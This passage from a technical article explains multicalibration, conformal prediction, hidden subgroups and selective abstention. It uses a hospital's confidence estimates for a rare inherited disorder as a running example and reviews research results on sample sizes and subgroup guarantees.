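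For a real list of groups, however, 2^m can be the larger problem. If we ignore constants and logarithms, dividing patients into cells beats the general rate only when 2^m is less than 1/ε, which means at most 11 groups at ε = 0.00025.

To prove that no method can do better than ε⁻³, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population with k kinds of patient, where k is about 1/ε. The true rate rises from one kind to the next like a staircase, and a hidden code shifts the steps slightly, by amounts of order 1/k. The argument then has three steps:

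1. Because the staircase only rises, the kinds whose true rate is below a given confidence value are always those before some cutoff. The proof chooses a small collection of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every such cutoff. Any tendency to overstate confidence on one side of a cutoff and understate it on the other then appears as an error in at least one group. A multicalibrated predictor must therefore be close to the true rate for most kinds of patient.
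2. If the predictor is close enough, someone could read the hidden code from its predictions.
3. Reading the code takes many cases. Telling apart two rates that differ by 1/k takes about k² cases, and there are k kinds of patient, which makes k³, or about ε⁻³.

Plain calibration allows a predictor to give the same average at every step of the staircase. The groups in this construction rule that out, so the predictor must learn nearly every rate.

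When *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* appeared, the only known methods with the ε⁻³ rate drew each confidence value partly at random, so two patients with identical records could receive different numbers. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removed this drawback. Simply drawing the random values once and keeping them fails when a few inputs are common. Suppose half of all cases have an input whose outcome is always 0 and the other half have one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 1/3 for the first input two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, with the probabilities reversed for the second input. Any fixed choice between 1/3 and 2/3 for each input has a calibration error of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's algorithm first estimates an interval for the true rate at each input, narrow for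 common inputs and wide for rare ones. It then restricts the random values to that interval before fixing them.

A hospital needs even more cases if it wants to predict several related quantities. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient's expected length of stay, its variance and its skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Variance can't be multicalibrated alone. If one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two, the variance is zero for each kind but 1/4 for an equal mix of the two, so no single variance is right for all three groups. Predicting the mean as well distinguishes the two kinds. With k quantities that build on one another in this way, the hospital needs about ε^−(k+2) cases when k is two or more, or about ε⁻⁵ for the three quantities in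 the example.

### Estimating the rare group directly

At the hospital's ε of 0.00025, ε⁻² is 16 million and ε⁻³ is 64 billion. These figures leave out constants and describe the worst possible population, so they are not estimates of what the hospital needs. They are also high because the same ε applies to every group. For a group with half of all patients, that ε would limit the error to 0.05 percentage points, which is stricter than any doctor requested.

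Estimating accuracy in the rare group alone takes far less data. The observed accuracy among n patients has a 95% margin of error of at most about 1/√n. With only the 25 patients already confirmed to have the disorder, that is about 20 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 patients with the disorder, which is about as many as a random sample of 80,000 patients would contain. If the hospital again selects patients with the disorder from its unlabelled records, it needs to confirm only 375 more diagnoses.

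The hospital could then report the group's observed accuracy as the confidence for every patient with the disorder. That number would be calibrated to within about 5 points for the group, but it would no longer distinguish easy cases from difficult ones. Keeping ten confidence levels, each with a 5-point margin, would take about 400 cases per level, or 4,000 patients with the disorder.

Overriding the confidence values of so few patients has little effect on the large groups. In a group with half of all patients, it adds at most two percentage points to the average calibration error.

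### When the correction helped and when it overfitted

Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested whether correcting a trained model was worth the data it used in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They ran two kinds of multicalibration algorithm, the original loop and a newer family based on game theory, more than 45,000 times. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and they mainly measured calibration error in the worst group.

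On tables of personal and financial data, models that were already calibrated overall gained little from correction. In a US medical spending survey of about 11,000 people, the original loop raised a simple neural network's worst-group error from 8.6 to 10.4 percentage points and lowered its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. The newer family lowered the error to 7.6 points, but that improvement was within the variation between runs.

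Models with poor calibration gained much more. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to be overconfident, the original loop reduced the worst-group error on the same survey from 28.7 to 10.4 points. But *isotonic regression*, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed frequency without using group information, reduced it to 12.2.

The loop's results on this survey were identical for all six types of model, probably because the best version used all the training data for the correction and none for the model, and so was in effect a new model. This makes the comparison less useful to a hospital that wants to correct a good model with a small calibration set.

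Larger datasets gave better results. The original loop reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments on images and text, in one case from 7 to 2 points for a model that detects tumours in tissue images. But it needed careful tuning, and many settings did no better than leaving the model alone. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first.

### Evidence from Meta's production models

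MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, is the largest known deployment of multicalibration. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country, instead of listing groups, and MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees to correct the existing model. The trees also receive the model's current prediction as a feature, so they can correct a particular confidence range within a particular group. Because one correction can create errors elsewhere, MCGrad repeats the process until the average loss on held-out data stops improving.

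On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original loop. This was the largest error across many automatically generated groups, measured with the noise-adjusted metric of Guy and colleagues. For short lists of groups chosen in advance, the average reductions were 54% for MCGrad and 36% for the original loop. Tax and colleagues disagree with Hansen and colleagues, and conclude that isotonic regression is not an adequate substitute.

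The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on an employment dataset with 3.2 million people, but by only 4% on a credit dataset with 30,000 and 2.8% on the medical survey. There was little evidence of miscalibration in the survey to begin with. A hospital's set of 5,000 calibration cases is much closer in size to the survey than to the employment dataset.

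Tax and colleagues also report results for 147 models in use at Meta. In live tests of 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. It reduced overall calibration error for 86% of the other 120 models and log loss, a standard measure of the quality of probabilities, for 88.7%. A second round of tests on 65 models gave similar results. When results got worse, it was often because engineers had set up the training or test data incorrectly.

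These results are strong for whole populations, but they provide almost no evidence about small groups, because none of the production results are broken down by group. The default settings also make corrections for a very small group impossible, because each branch of a tree must end in at least 160 training cases. With 25 patients who have the disorder, no tree could split on it, so the correction would treat them like other patients with similar records. The hospital would need about 32,000 randomly chosen cases to have 160 with the disorder. Another default raises the minimum when confidence is high, to about 222 cases at 90%. The stopping rule doesn't protect the group either, because a correction can increase the loss for 0.5% of patients and still lower the average.

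Lowering the 160-case minimum would let the trees fit chance patterns among the 25. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, studied the theory behind methods like MCGrad and found a similar trade-off. The original loop rounds confidence values into bins at every step, and bins with too few cases don't generalize to new data. Feeding the prediction back as a feature means rounding is needed only once, at the end. But the trees must then be flexible enough to correct individual confidence ranges, and more flexible trees need more data.

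An earlier guarantee for this approach held only on average over groups, so one group could still have a large error. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved a guarantee for every group on the list, if the trees are flexible enough. They still weight each group's error by the group's share, so the hospital would again need an ε of 0.00025 to limit the error for patients with the disorder to 5 points.

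## Protecting groups that nobody recorded

So far the hospital's records have shown who has the inherited disorder. If the disorder isn't recorded, the hospital's options depend on the rest of the record. The laboratory values might determine exactly who has the disorder, even if nobody has written down the rule. They might only make the disorder more or less likely, so that the hospital has to guess. Or the records of patients with the disorder might look just like everyone else's.

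### Hidden groups in medical imaging

Radiology has well-known examples of the problem. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a model that detects collapsed lungs, which can be fatal if untreated, in chest X-rays. Its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating cases with the condition from cases without it, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but 0.77 for patients who did not. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

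Another model found 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 90% of the subtle ones. Just 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the 90% figure depends on about four missed cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can label subgroups in advance, but only the ones they think of. A doctor can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the team noticed the chest drains, but may overlook a rare group. The third way is to cluster cases by the model's internal features and compare a cluster with many errors to one with few. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. It failed on X-rays of limbs. The model was much worse at detecting degenerative joint disease than other abnormalities, but the two clusters had similar shares of cases with the disease, 12% and 8%.

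*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason. Training makes deep networks ignore variation irrelevant to their task, so their internal features may no longer distinguish the images on which they fail. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups that matter clinically may not match recorded attributes, so those attributes are not always a good substitute for internal features.

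### Groups that a simple rule can pick out

Multicalibration can protect a group that nobody has named, because the groups it covers can include every one that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree or a combination of four attributes, picks out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call these groups *computationally identifiable*. Suppose the patients with the disorder are exactly those with low potassium, low magnesium, normal blood pressure and no prescription for diuretics. A predictor that is multicalibrated for all combinations of four attributes protects them, even if no one at the hospital has heard of the disorder.

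The number of labelled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 77,520 combinations of four attribute values. Treating each combination as a group takes about four times as many cases as 20 groups would. With 200 attributes there are about a billion combinations, which take about seven times as many cases as 20 groups. Computing time is a bigger obstacle because the original algorithm checks the groups one by one, so a billion groups would take about 50 million times as long as 20.

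### The search as a learning problem

To avoid checking every group, the hospital can turn the search into a prediction problem. For each calibration patient, it takes 1 if the system's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and subtracts the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the result is +0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. These residuals average zero in a calibrated group. If the system is right for only 60% of a group, they average

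0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3

A miscalibrated group is therefore one whose rule helps to predict the residuals, and ordinary machine learning software can look for such rules. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the correction loop makes progress with any rule that has at least some minimum correlation with the residuals, even if it isn't the best rule or doesn't come from the chosen class.

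They also proved the converse, that an algorithm that achieves multicalibration can be used to solve this learning problem, which is thought to be very hard in the worst case. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the computing time for some classes must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proved a similar equivalence for gaps in false-positive rates, but found that heuristic searches work well in practice.

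A large search will also turn up false alarms. Suppose the system's stated confidence and true accuracy are both 90% in each of 77,520 groups of 25 patients. By chance, it would be right for 15 or fewer patients in about six of these groups, which would look like an accuracy of 60% or less. The hospital needs new labelled cases to tell such groups from real failures. To find these cases, it can apply the rule to the 200,000 unlabelled records and confirm diagnoses only for the patients the rule picks out.

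*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows how much extra data the faster search needs. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules and ε the permitted share-weighted error. An algorithm that can go through all the rules needs about ε⁻³ + d·ε⁻² cases. One that relies on learning software to find the best-fitting rule needs about d·ε⁻³, and when d is at least about 1/ε, no algorithm of this kind can manage with far fewer. For weighted scores of 20 laboratory values, d is 21, so at ε = 0.01 the two algorithms need about 1.2 million and 21 million cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. As before, neither would protect a group with a 0.5% share at this ε.

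Checking a finished predictor can be harder than training one. An auditor looking for the worst-calibrated group must consider whether the predictor is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. With ten levels there are 1,024 combinations, and Okoroafor's method runs a separate search for each. For some classes, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the answer unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

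An auditor can avoid this by estimating a stricter error that allows a different worst group at each level. This takes only 20 searches, and if the stricter error is small, so is the ordinary one. But with 20 laboratory values and ten levels, estimating the stricter error requires roughly seven times as many labelled cases.

### Guessing membership through a proxy

If no rule identifies the patients exactly, the hospital can train a second model, called a proxy, to guess who has the disorder. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, studied this for cases where one dataset has the true answers and another has the group labels. For example, if the hospital's 5,000 calibration records don't mention the disorder but its 200,000 unlabelled records do, it can train the proxy on the unlabelled records and apply it to the calibration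 patients.

Let G be the true group, Ĝ the group that the proxy picks out, and r the fraction of all patients whom the proxy misclassifies. Using the share-weighted error from the previous section, Bharti and colleagues proved that

error(G) ≤ error(Ĝ) + min( r, √(r · MSE) )

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the system's stated confidence and the outcome. Replacing G with Ĝ affects only the misclassified patients, and each of them can contribute an error of at most 1, so the total changes by at most r. The square root gives a better bound when the MSE is smaller than r.

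To bound the error inside the group, we divide by the group's share, so the proxy for a rare group has to be extremely accurate. In the table, we assume that 1,000 of the 200,000 patients have the disorder and that the system is perfectly calibrated for the patients the proxy flags.

| Proxy | Patients misclassified | Largest possible error inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 1,000 | 100 points |
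| Finds 80% of the group, and 80% of its flags are right | 400 | 40 points |
| Finds 95% of the group, and 95% of its flags are right | 100 | 10 points |
| Finds 97.5% of the group, and 97.5% of its flags are right | 50 | 5 points |

A proxy that flags nobody is correct for 99.5% of patients, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a proxy is useful. The square root helps here only if the system's MSE is below 0.005.

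Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on census data and on 127,118 chest X-rays. In the X-ray experiment, they hid each patient's sex and race and used guesses from the images as proxies. The proxies were wrong about whether a patient was a woman in 2.7% of cases, whether a patient was Black in 3.9%, and whether a patient was a Black woman in 2.0%. For one model, the bound on the share-weighted error of the worst group was 0.42. Correcting the model on the proxy groups lowered the bound to 0.13. In two census experiments, the same correction lowered it from 0.21 to 0.13 and from 0.25 to 0.09.

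These are large improvements, but a bound of 0.13 still allows an error of 26 percentage points in a group with half of all patients, and an error of any size in a group with less than 13% of them. Correcting the model can't remove the part of the bound that comes from the proxy's mistakes.

The fractional memberships of Bairaktari and colleagues offer a similar approach for prediction sets. Coverage for the fractional members equals coverage for the true group if the membership probabilities are correct given both the record and the true diagnosis. To estimate these probabilities, the hospital needs patients for whom it knows both the disorder and the diagnosis, so its unlabelled records are not enough.

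### When the records reveal nothing

Suppose a system makes errors for 2% of most patients but for 30% of a hidden group, which makes up 10% of the population. The hidden group's records look exactly like everyone else's, and within each group the error rate is the same whatever the record says. The overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

so the system reports 95.2% confidence for everyone.

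Hidden-group patients make up 10% of any group defined by the records, so the system's accuracy in each such group is 95.2%. The system is perfectly multicalibrated for every class of rules. But it is right only 70% of the time for the hidden group, so its confidence there is 25 points too high.

More data or a better search would not help, because 95.2% is the correct probability given everything in the record. A proxy would be no better than a random guess. Bharti and colleagues' bound still holds if the proxy flags nobody, but it only guarantees that the error in the hidden group is at most 68 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may offer no meaningful protection when the available attributes can't identify a group.

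With prediction sets, the hospital could still guarantee the hidden group 95% coverage by raising coverage across all patients to 99.5%, as in the earlier method for all groups above a minimum share. This doesn't work for a single confidence number, because lowering it to 70% for everyone would make it far too low for the other 90% of patients.

The hospital would have to collect new information, such as genetic test results. Testing 1,000 of its calibration patients would identify about 100 members of the hidden group, enough to measure the system's accuracy for them to within about 9 percentage points. But the hospital would also have to test new patients to report the right confidence in the system's predictions for them.

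### Learning groups from the scores

Several methods look for groups of patients whose nonconformity scores behave alike, without using any group labels. They are meant to reduce one part of Min and colleagues' three-part bound, the difference between the threshold used and the right one for each patient. They can't remove the error from having few calibration cases. Even a method that found the 25 patients with the disorder perfectly would have only 25 scores for them.

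*Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) divides the possible records into regions, each with its own threshold. A small model assigns patients to regions, and the algorithm alternates between improving the assignments and the thresholds, using the pinball loss. Patients with very different records can share a region if the predictive model is about equally uncertain about them.

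Because the method fits its regions and thresholds to the same calibration data, it loses the usual distribution-free guarantee even for average coverage. Kiyani and colleagues instead proved a bound on the average squared gap between pointwise coverage and the target, assuming that the scores are bounded and not too densely clustered. With 5,000 cases and 20 regions, one term of the bound is at least 3.7, although the squared gap cannot exceed about 0.9 at a 95% target. If p is a bound on the average squared gap, coverage in a group that makes up a share π of the population can be off by as much as √(p/π). For the disorder, this is 14 times the possible error in average coverage.

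The measured results are much better. Kiyani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 overlapping groups that Jung and colleagues had used for BatchGCP, but gave BatchGCP only 18 of the groups and their own method none. With 50,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, their method matched BatchGCP on the 18 listed groups and came closer to the target on the other two. But each of these groups contained half the population, and a single attribute in the data identified it.

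*Posterior Conformal Prediction* (Zhang and Candès, 2024) assumes that the scores come from a few clusters and estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each one. For a new patient, the method draws cluster labels at random from that patient's probabilities. It then weights each calibration patient by how likely their own probabilities were to produce the same draws. Suppose the new patient's probabilities for three clusters are 70%, 20% and 10%, and ten draws pick those clusters 7, 2 and 1 times. A calibration patient with the same probabilities gets about 118,000 times the weight of one with 10%, 20% and 70%.

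Zhang and Candès proved that coverage is at least 1−α among patients with the same drawn labels. This guarantee requires only exchangeability, so it holds even if the clusters are wrong. However, patients with the disorder could share their labels with many others, and coverage could then be low for them even if it is at least 1−α for everyone with those labels. A stronger bound for individual patients holds only if the scores come from such a mixture. If a patient resembles fewer than 19 calibration patients and the rest have almost no weight, a 95% interval becomes infinite, as it does for a recorded group of that size.

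In tests on crime rates in US communities with a 90% target, Zhang and Candès searched for the slice of the data with the worst coverage. The worst coverage they found was about 80% for split conformal prediction and close to 90% for their method, with intervals of similar length. In a medical survey, they also found a hidden group within a recorded one. Setting a separate threshold for women lowered coverage for women whose records were less typical of women, and their method corrected this.

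*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, from October 2026, describes a method (SGCP) that keeps the standard guarantee more directly. SGCP estimates a distribution of scores for each patient, again as a mixture of a few shared components. It converts every score into a percentile of that patient's distribution and then runs split conformal prediction on the percentiles. Since it learns the distributions from separate data, average coverage is at least 1−α however poor they are. For a group G, coverage is at least

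1 − α − Δ_G

where Δ_G is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the percentiles in the group and in the whole population. If the estimated distributions were exactly right, Δ_G would be zero for every group that the records define. In practice, the hospital can't measure it without knowing who is in the group, and 25 scores would be too few to estimate it well.

The experiments compared SGCP with several other methods on four datasets, with a 90% coverage target. One of those methods, FaReG, from *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026), looks for explicit groups in a model's internal features. The table shows how far group coverage was from the target on average, above or below, in percentage points.

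| Dataset | Single threshold | FaReG | SGCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic heart diagnoses | 14.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Nursery-school admissions | 20.4 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | 27.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7 | 7.4 | 6.2 |

SGCP's prediction sets were also smaller than those from a single threshold on all four datasets. But its lead over FaReG on the synthetic data is within the variation between runs, and the single-threshold results look suspicious. On the nursery data, a single threshold covered only 84% of all cases on average over 20 runs, although split conformal prediction should reach at least 90% on exchangeable data. The data split or the implementation may have been faulty.

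The groups are also a weak test of protection for rare patients. In the hospital records, they were defined by race, gender and insurance status, with two categories each, and in the tissue images they were the four diagnoses. None of the reported results is for a group as small as 0.5% on its own.

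## Abstaining without failing the rare group

Machine learning researchers call abstaining on uncertain cases *selective prediction* or selective classification. The system needs a rule for when to answer. For example, it might answer only when its prediction set contains exactly one diagnosis, or only when its confidence is at least a threshold τ. Researchers in this area call the fraction of cases answered "coverage", but *answered share* avoids confusion with the coverage of prediction sets.

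### Why 95% coverage is not 95% accuracy

The 95% coverage of the hospital's prediction sets is an average over short and long sets. Long sets may almost always contain the true diagnosis, so short sets can miss it more than 5% of the time. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis, and the sets miss the true diagnosis for 50 of the 1,000. If all 50 are among the 400, the single diagnosis is right for only 350 of them, or 87.5%.

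Guaranteeing coverage within a group doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the cases the system chooses to answer. If the prediction sets miss the truth for a fraction α of the group and the system answers a fraction a of it, up to α/a of those answers can be wrong. With 95% coverage and 10% of cases answered, up to half of the answers could be wrong.

The hospital could raise the coverage target to compensate. If 40% of cases got an answer, 98% coverage would limit errors among those answers to 5%. But higher coverage makes the sets larger, so fewer of them contain only one diagnosis, and the target has to rise again.

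### Two ways to bound errors among answers

The hospital can instead count errors among the answered cases directly. It fixes the rule for answering, applies it to the group's calibration patients and ignores those on whom the system abstains. If the system answers m patients and gets k wrong, the hospital can state with confidence 1−δ that the group's true error rate among answers is at most r, provided that

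P(Binomial(m, r) ≤ k) ≤ δ

If the system makes no errors, this is the calculation behind the binomial tolerance limit, and certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 answered cases. If the system answers 40% of the group, the hospital needs about 148 patients with the disorder. One error raises that to about 233, and two raise it to about 310. The hospital has only 25 patients, so the system would answer about ten, and even if all ten answers were correct, they would only show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 26%.

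The hospital must choose the rule before it counts the errors. If it tries ten confidence thresholds and keeps the best, it can allow each test only a tenth of the 5% risk of wrongly passing a threshold. That raises the requirement to 104 answered cases without an error, or 260 patients with the disorder. It can instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. The guarantee is then wrong only if the first threshold with a true error rate above 5% passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. However, the strictest threshold leaves the fewest answered cases, and its test still requires at least 59.

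The other procedure puts a threshold on a multicalibrated confidence score. Let π be the group's share of all patients and a the answered share inside the group. If the share-weighted calibration error is at most ε, the error rate among the group's answers is at most

(1−τ) + ε/(πa)

Every answered patient has a stated confidence of at least τ, so if those confidences were perfectly accurate, the error rate would be at most 1−τ. Miscalibration can add errors for at most a fraction ε of the whole population, which is at most ε/(πa) of the group's answers. The bound holds for every listed group and every threshold at once, so the hospital can change τ later without a new test.

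The condition on the answered share is hard to meet for a rare group. With τ at 97%, a 5% limit on errors leaves two percentage points for miscalibration. If the system answers 40% of the cases in each group, ε can be at most 0.004 for a group that contains half of all patients, but at most 0.00004 for the inherited disorder. The ε of 0.00025 that kept the disorder's average calibration error within 5 points would allow a calibration error of 12.5 points among the answered cases. For a single recorded group, counting errors directly takes far fewer cases than achieving such a small ε.

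### How abstention can widen the gap between groups

A hospital might skip these checks and use one confidence threshold for everyone, hoping that answering less often will reduce errors in every group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets. In each, models learn to rely on an attribute that usually, but not always, goes with the right answer. Each group was one combination of answer and attribute, and the table shows what happened to the group with the lowest initial accuracy as the model abstained more.

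| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

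Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the model answered half the examples instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On CelebA, the worst group was usually blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The more confident the model was about their hair colour, the more likely it was to be wrong.

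Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A system with threshold τ abstains on margins between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins in a group, accuracy among the group's answers is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

They proved a result for symmetric distributions that are *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function F is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions have this property. For a group with such a distribution, a higher threshold never lowers accuracy if the model is right for at least half of the group without abstaining, and never raises it if the model is right for less than half.

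For example, suppose the margins in two groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 1 in the larger group and −0.25 in the rare group. Without abstention, accuracy is 84% in the larger group and 40% in the rare group. At τ = 1, it is 96% and 32%. Most of the rare group's margins are negative, so its confident correct answers lie further from the mean than its confident errors, and raising the threshold removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors.

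The gap can also widen when abstention helps both groups. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. To match the reference in the worst group at every threshold, a model must satisfy

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (error rate of others) / (error rate of worst group)

where f(0) is the density of margins at zero, which measures how common borderline cases are. (The condition assumes that both groups start with more than 50% accuracy.) If the error rates are 5% and 35%, borderline cases must be at least seven times as common in the worst group. The models in the experiments fell well short of the reference.

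*Group DRO* is a training method that minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention. When the model started from this more equal accuracy, abstaining improved the worst groups at close to the reference rate, with small gaps left on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. But group DRO requires group labels during training and enough training cases. Blond men were nearly as rare in CelebA as the disorder is at the hospital, but CelebA still had more than a thousand of them.

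### Abstaining on arbitrary test cases

So far, new patients have come from the same population as the calibration patients. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies what abstention can guarantee when the new cases are arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary. One of its examples is lung-scan software trained before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19.

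Their method makes yes-or-no predictions. It needs labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled test cases. The same rule must determine the right answer in both, and this rule must belong to a known class with limited VC dimension. The algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled cases.
2. It looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the test cases.
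3. It abstains wherever the two disagree.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, not counting cases on which it already abstains.

The true rule agrees with h on the training cases, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, h is therefore wrong on at most a fraction ε of the batch. The algorithm never abstains on a training case, and it stops after at most 1/ε rounds, so it rarely abstains on new cases that resemble the training data.

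For new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1−δ, wrong answers make up at most 2ε* of the test distribution and abstentions at most ε* of the training distribution, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension and n is the number of cases in each batch. For weighted scores of 20 laboratory values, d is 21. With 5,000 cases in each batch and 95% confidence, ε* is 57%, so the limit on errors exceeds 100%. Reducing ε* to 5% takes about a million labelled cases and a million unlabelled ones. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate.

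The bound limits wrong answers as a fraction of all test cases, including those where the system abstains. If a system answers 10% of cases and 1% of all cases get a wrong answer, a tenth of its answers are wrong.

The abstention rate on the test distribution can reach ε* plus the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If patients with the disorder went from 0.5% to 10% of cases and nothing else changed, the distance would be 9.5 percentage points. If the new cases were completely different from the old ones, the system could abstain on all of them.

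These averages don't protect a rare group even when nothing changes. With ε* at 5%, the system could abstain on every patient with the disorder, or give them all wrong answers, and still meet both guarantees.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of their approach on handwritten letters. It trains a second classifier to distinguish training cases from test cases, then abstains on whatever looks like a test case. They trained models on lower-case letters and built two test sets. Half of the first set was capitals, and half of the second was nearly identical copies of a few images that the model had misclassified. SelectiveNet, an existing neural network that learns when to abstain, was wrong on 0.8% of the images it answered in the first set but 77% in the second. It doesn't use the test batch to decide when to abstain, so it can't detect that one mistake appears thousands of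 times. The simple version had low error on both sets and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.

### Accepting or refusing a whole population

The search in step 2 can be very slow. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found faster algorithms for a different kind of refusal. Their system examines labelled training cases and unlabelled test cases, then either accepts the test population as a whole and returns a classifier, or rejects it and returns nothing. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1−δ:

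- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test population is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Soundness requires no assumption about the test inputs, but here too the rule that determines the answers must stay the same. If no rule in the chosen class fits both populations perfectly, the error limit becomes a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the smallest combined error that any single rule has on the two populations. Completeness is not guaranteed once the distributions differ, so the system may refuse everyone because of a harmless change.

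One of their algorithms compares the *moments* of the training and test data, which are averages of products of up to k input values. It rejects if the moments differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match and a polynomial is close to a good approximation of the true rule on the training population, it is also close to that approximation on the test population.

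The speed depends on strong assumptions about the training inputs. For decision trees, the inputs must be independent yes-or-no values, with both values equally likely. For several other classes, the inputs can follow a standard normal distribution. Hospital records meet neither condition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks and to more training distributions. But some classes remain slow. Klivans and colleagues proved that the running time for convex sets must grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although ordinary learning is much faster.

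A single decision for everyone also works poorly for a group that makes up only 0.5% of patients. If the system accepts with ε at 1%, it could be wrong for every patient with the disorder. The hospital could apply the test to these patients alone, but it would then need labelled training cases from the same group, and it has few of them.

### Who bears the cost of refusals

When a system abstains, the patient may wait longer or need more tests, and a low error rate can hide how often this happens in a group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines this problem in image classifiers, where the worst group's error rate is sometimes low because the model abstained on most of that group. It therefore reports the gap between the overall share of images answered and the lowest share in any group. It gives a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its images. If the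 system answered 40% of the cases in the hospital's group, that would be about ten cases, too few to report an error rate under this rule.

The hospital can measure the answered share without knowing any diagnoses, so it could do this before paying for new labels. Running the system on the roughly 1,000 unlabelled records of patients with the disorder would give the group's answered share to within about 3 percentage points.

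*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", where an institution uses uncertainty as a pretext for refusing people it does not want to serve. Goldwasser and colleagues are concerned that their own method could give developers an alternative to collecting representative data. They advise against using it to classify gender from faces, where commercial systems have been highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, and recommend more diverse training data.

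One response is to abstain less on small groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention has a disparate impact on these groups. It proposes using evidence from the broader groups they belong to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. Patients with the disorder would get more answers, but those answers would rely on other patients, in whom common illnesses look different than they do in patients with the disorder.

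### The case for equal coverage

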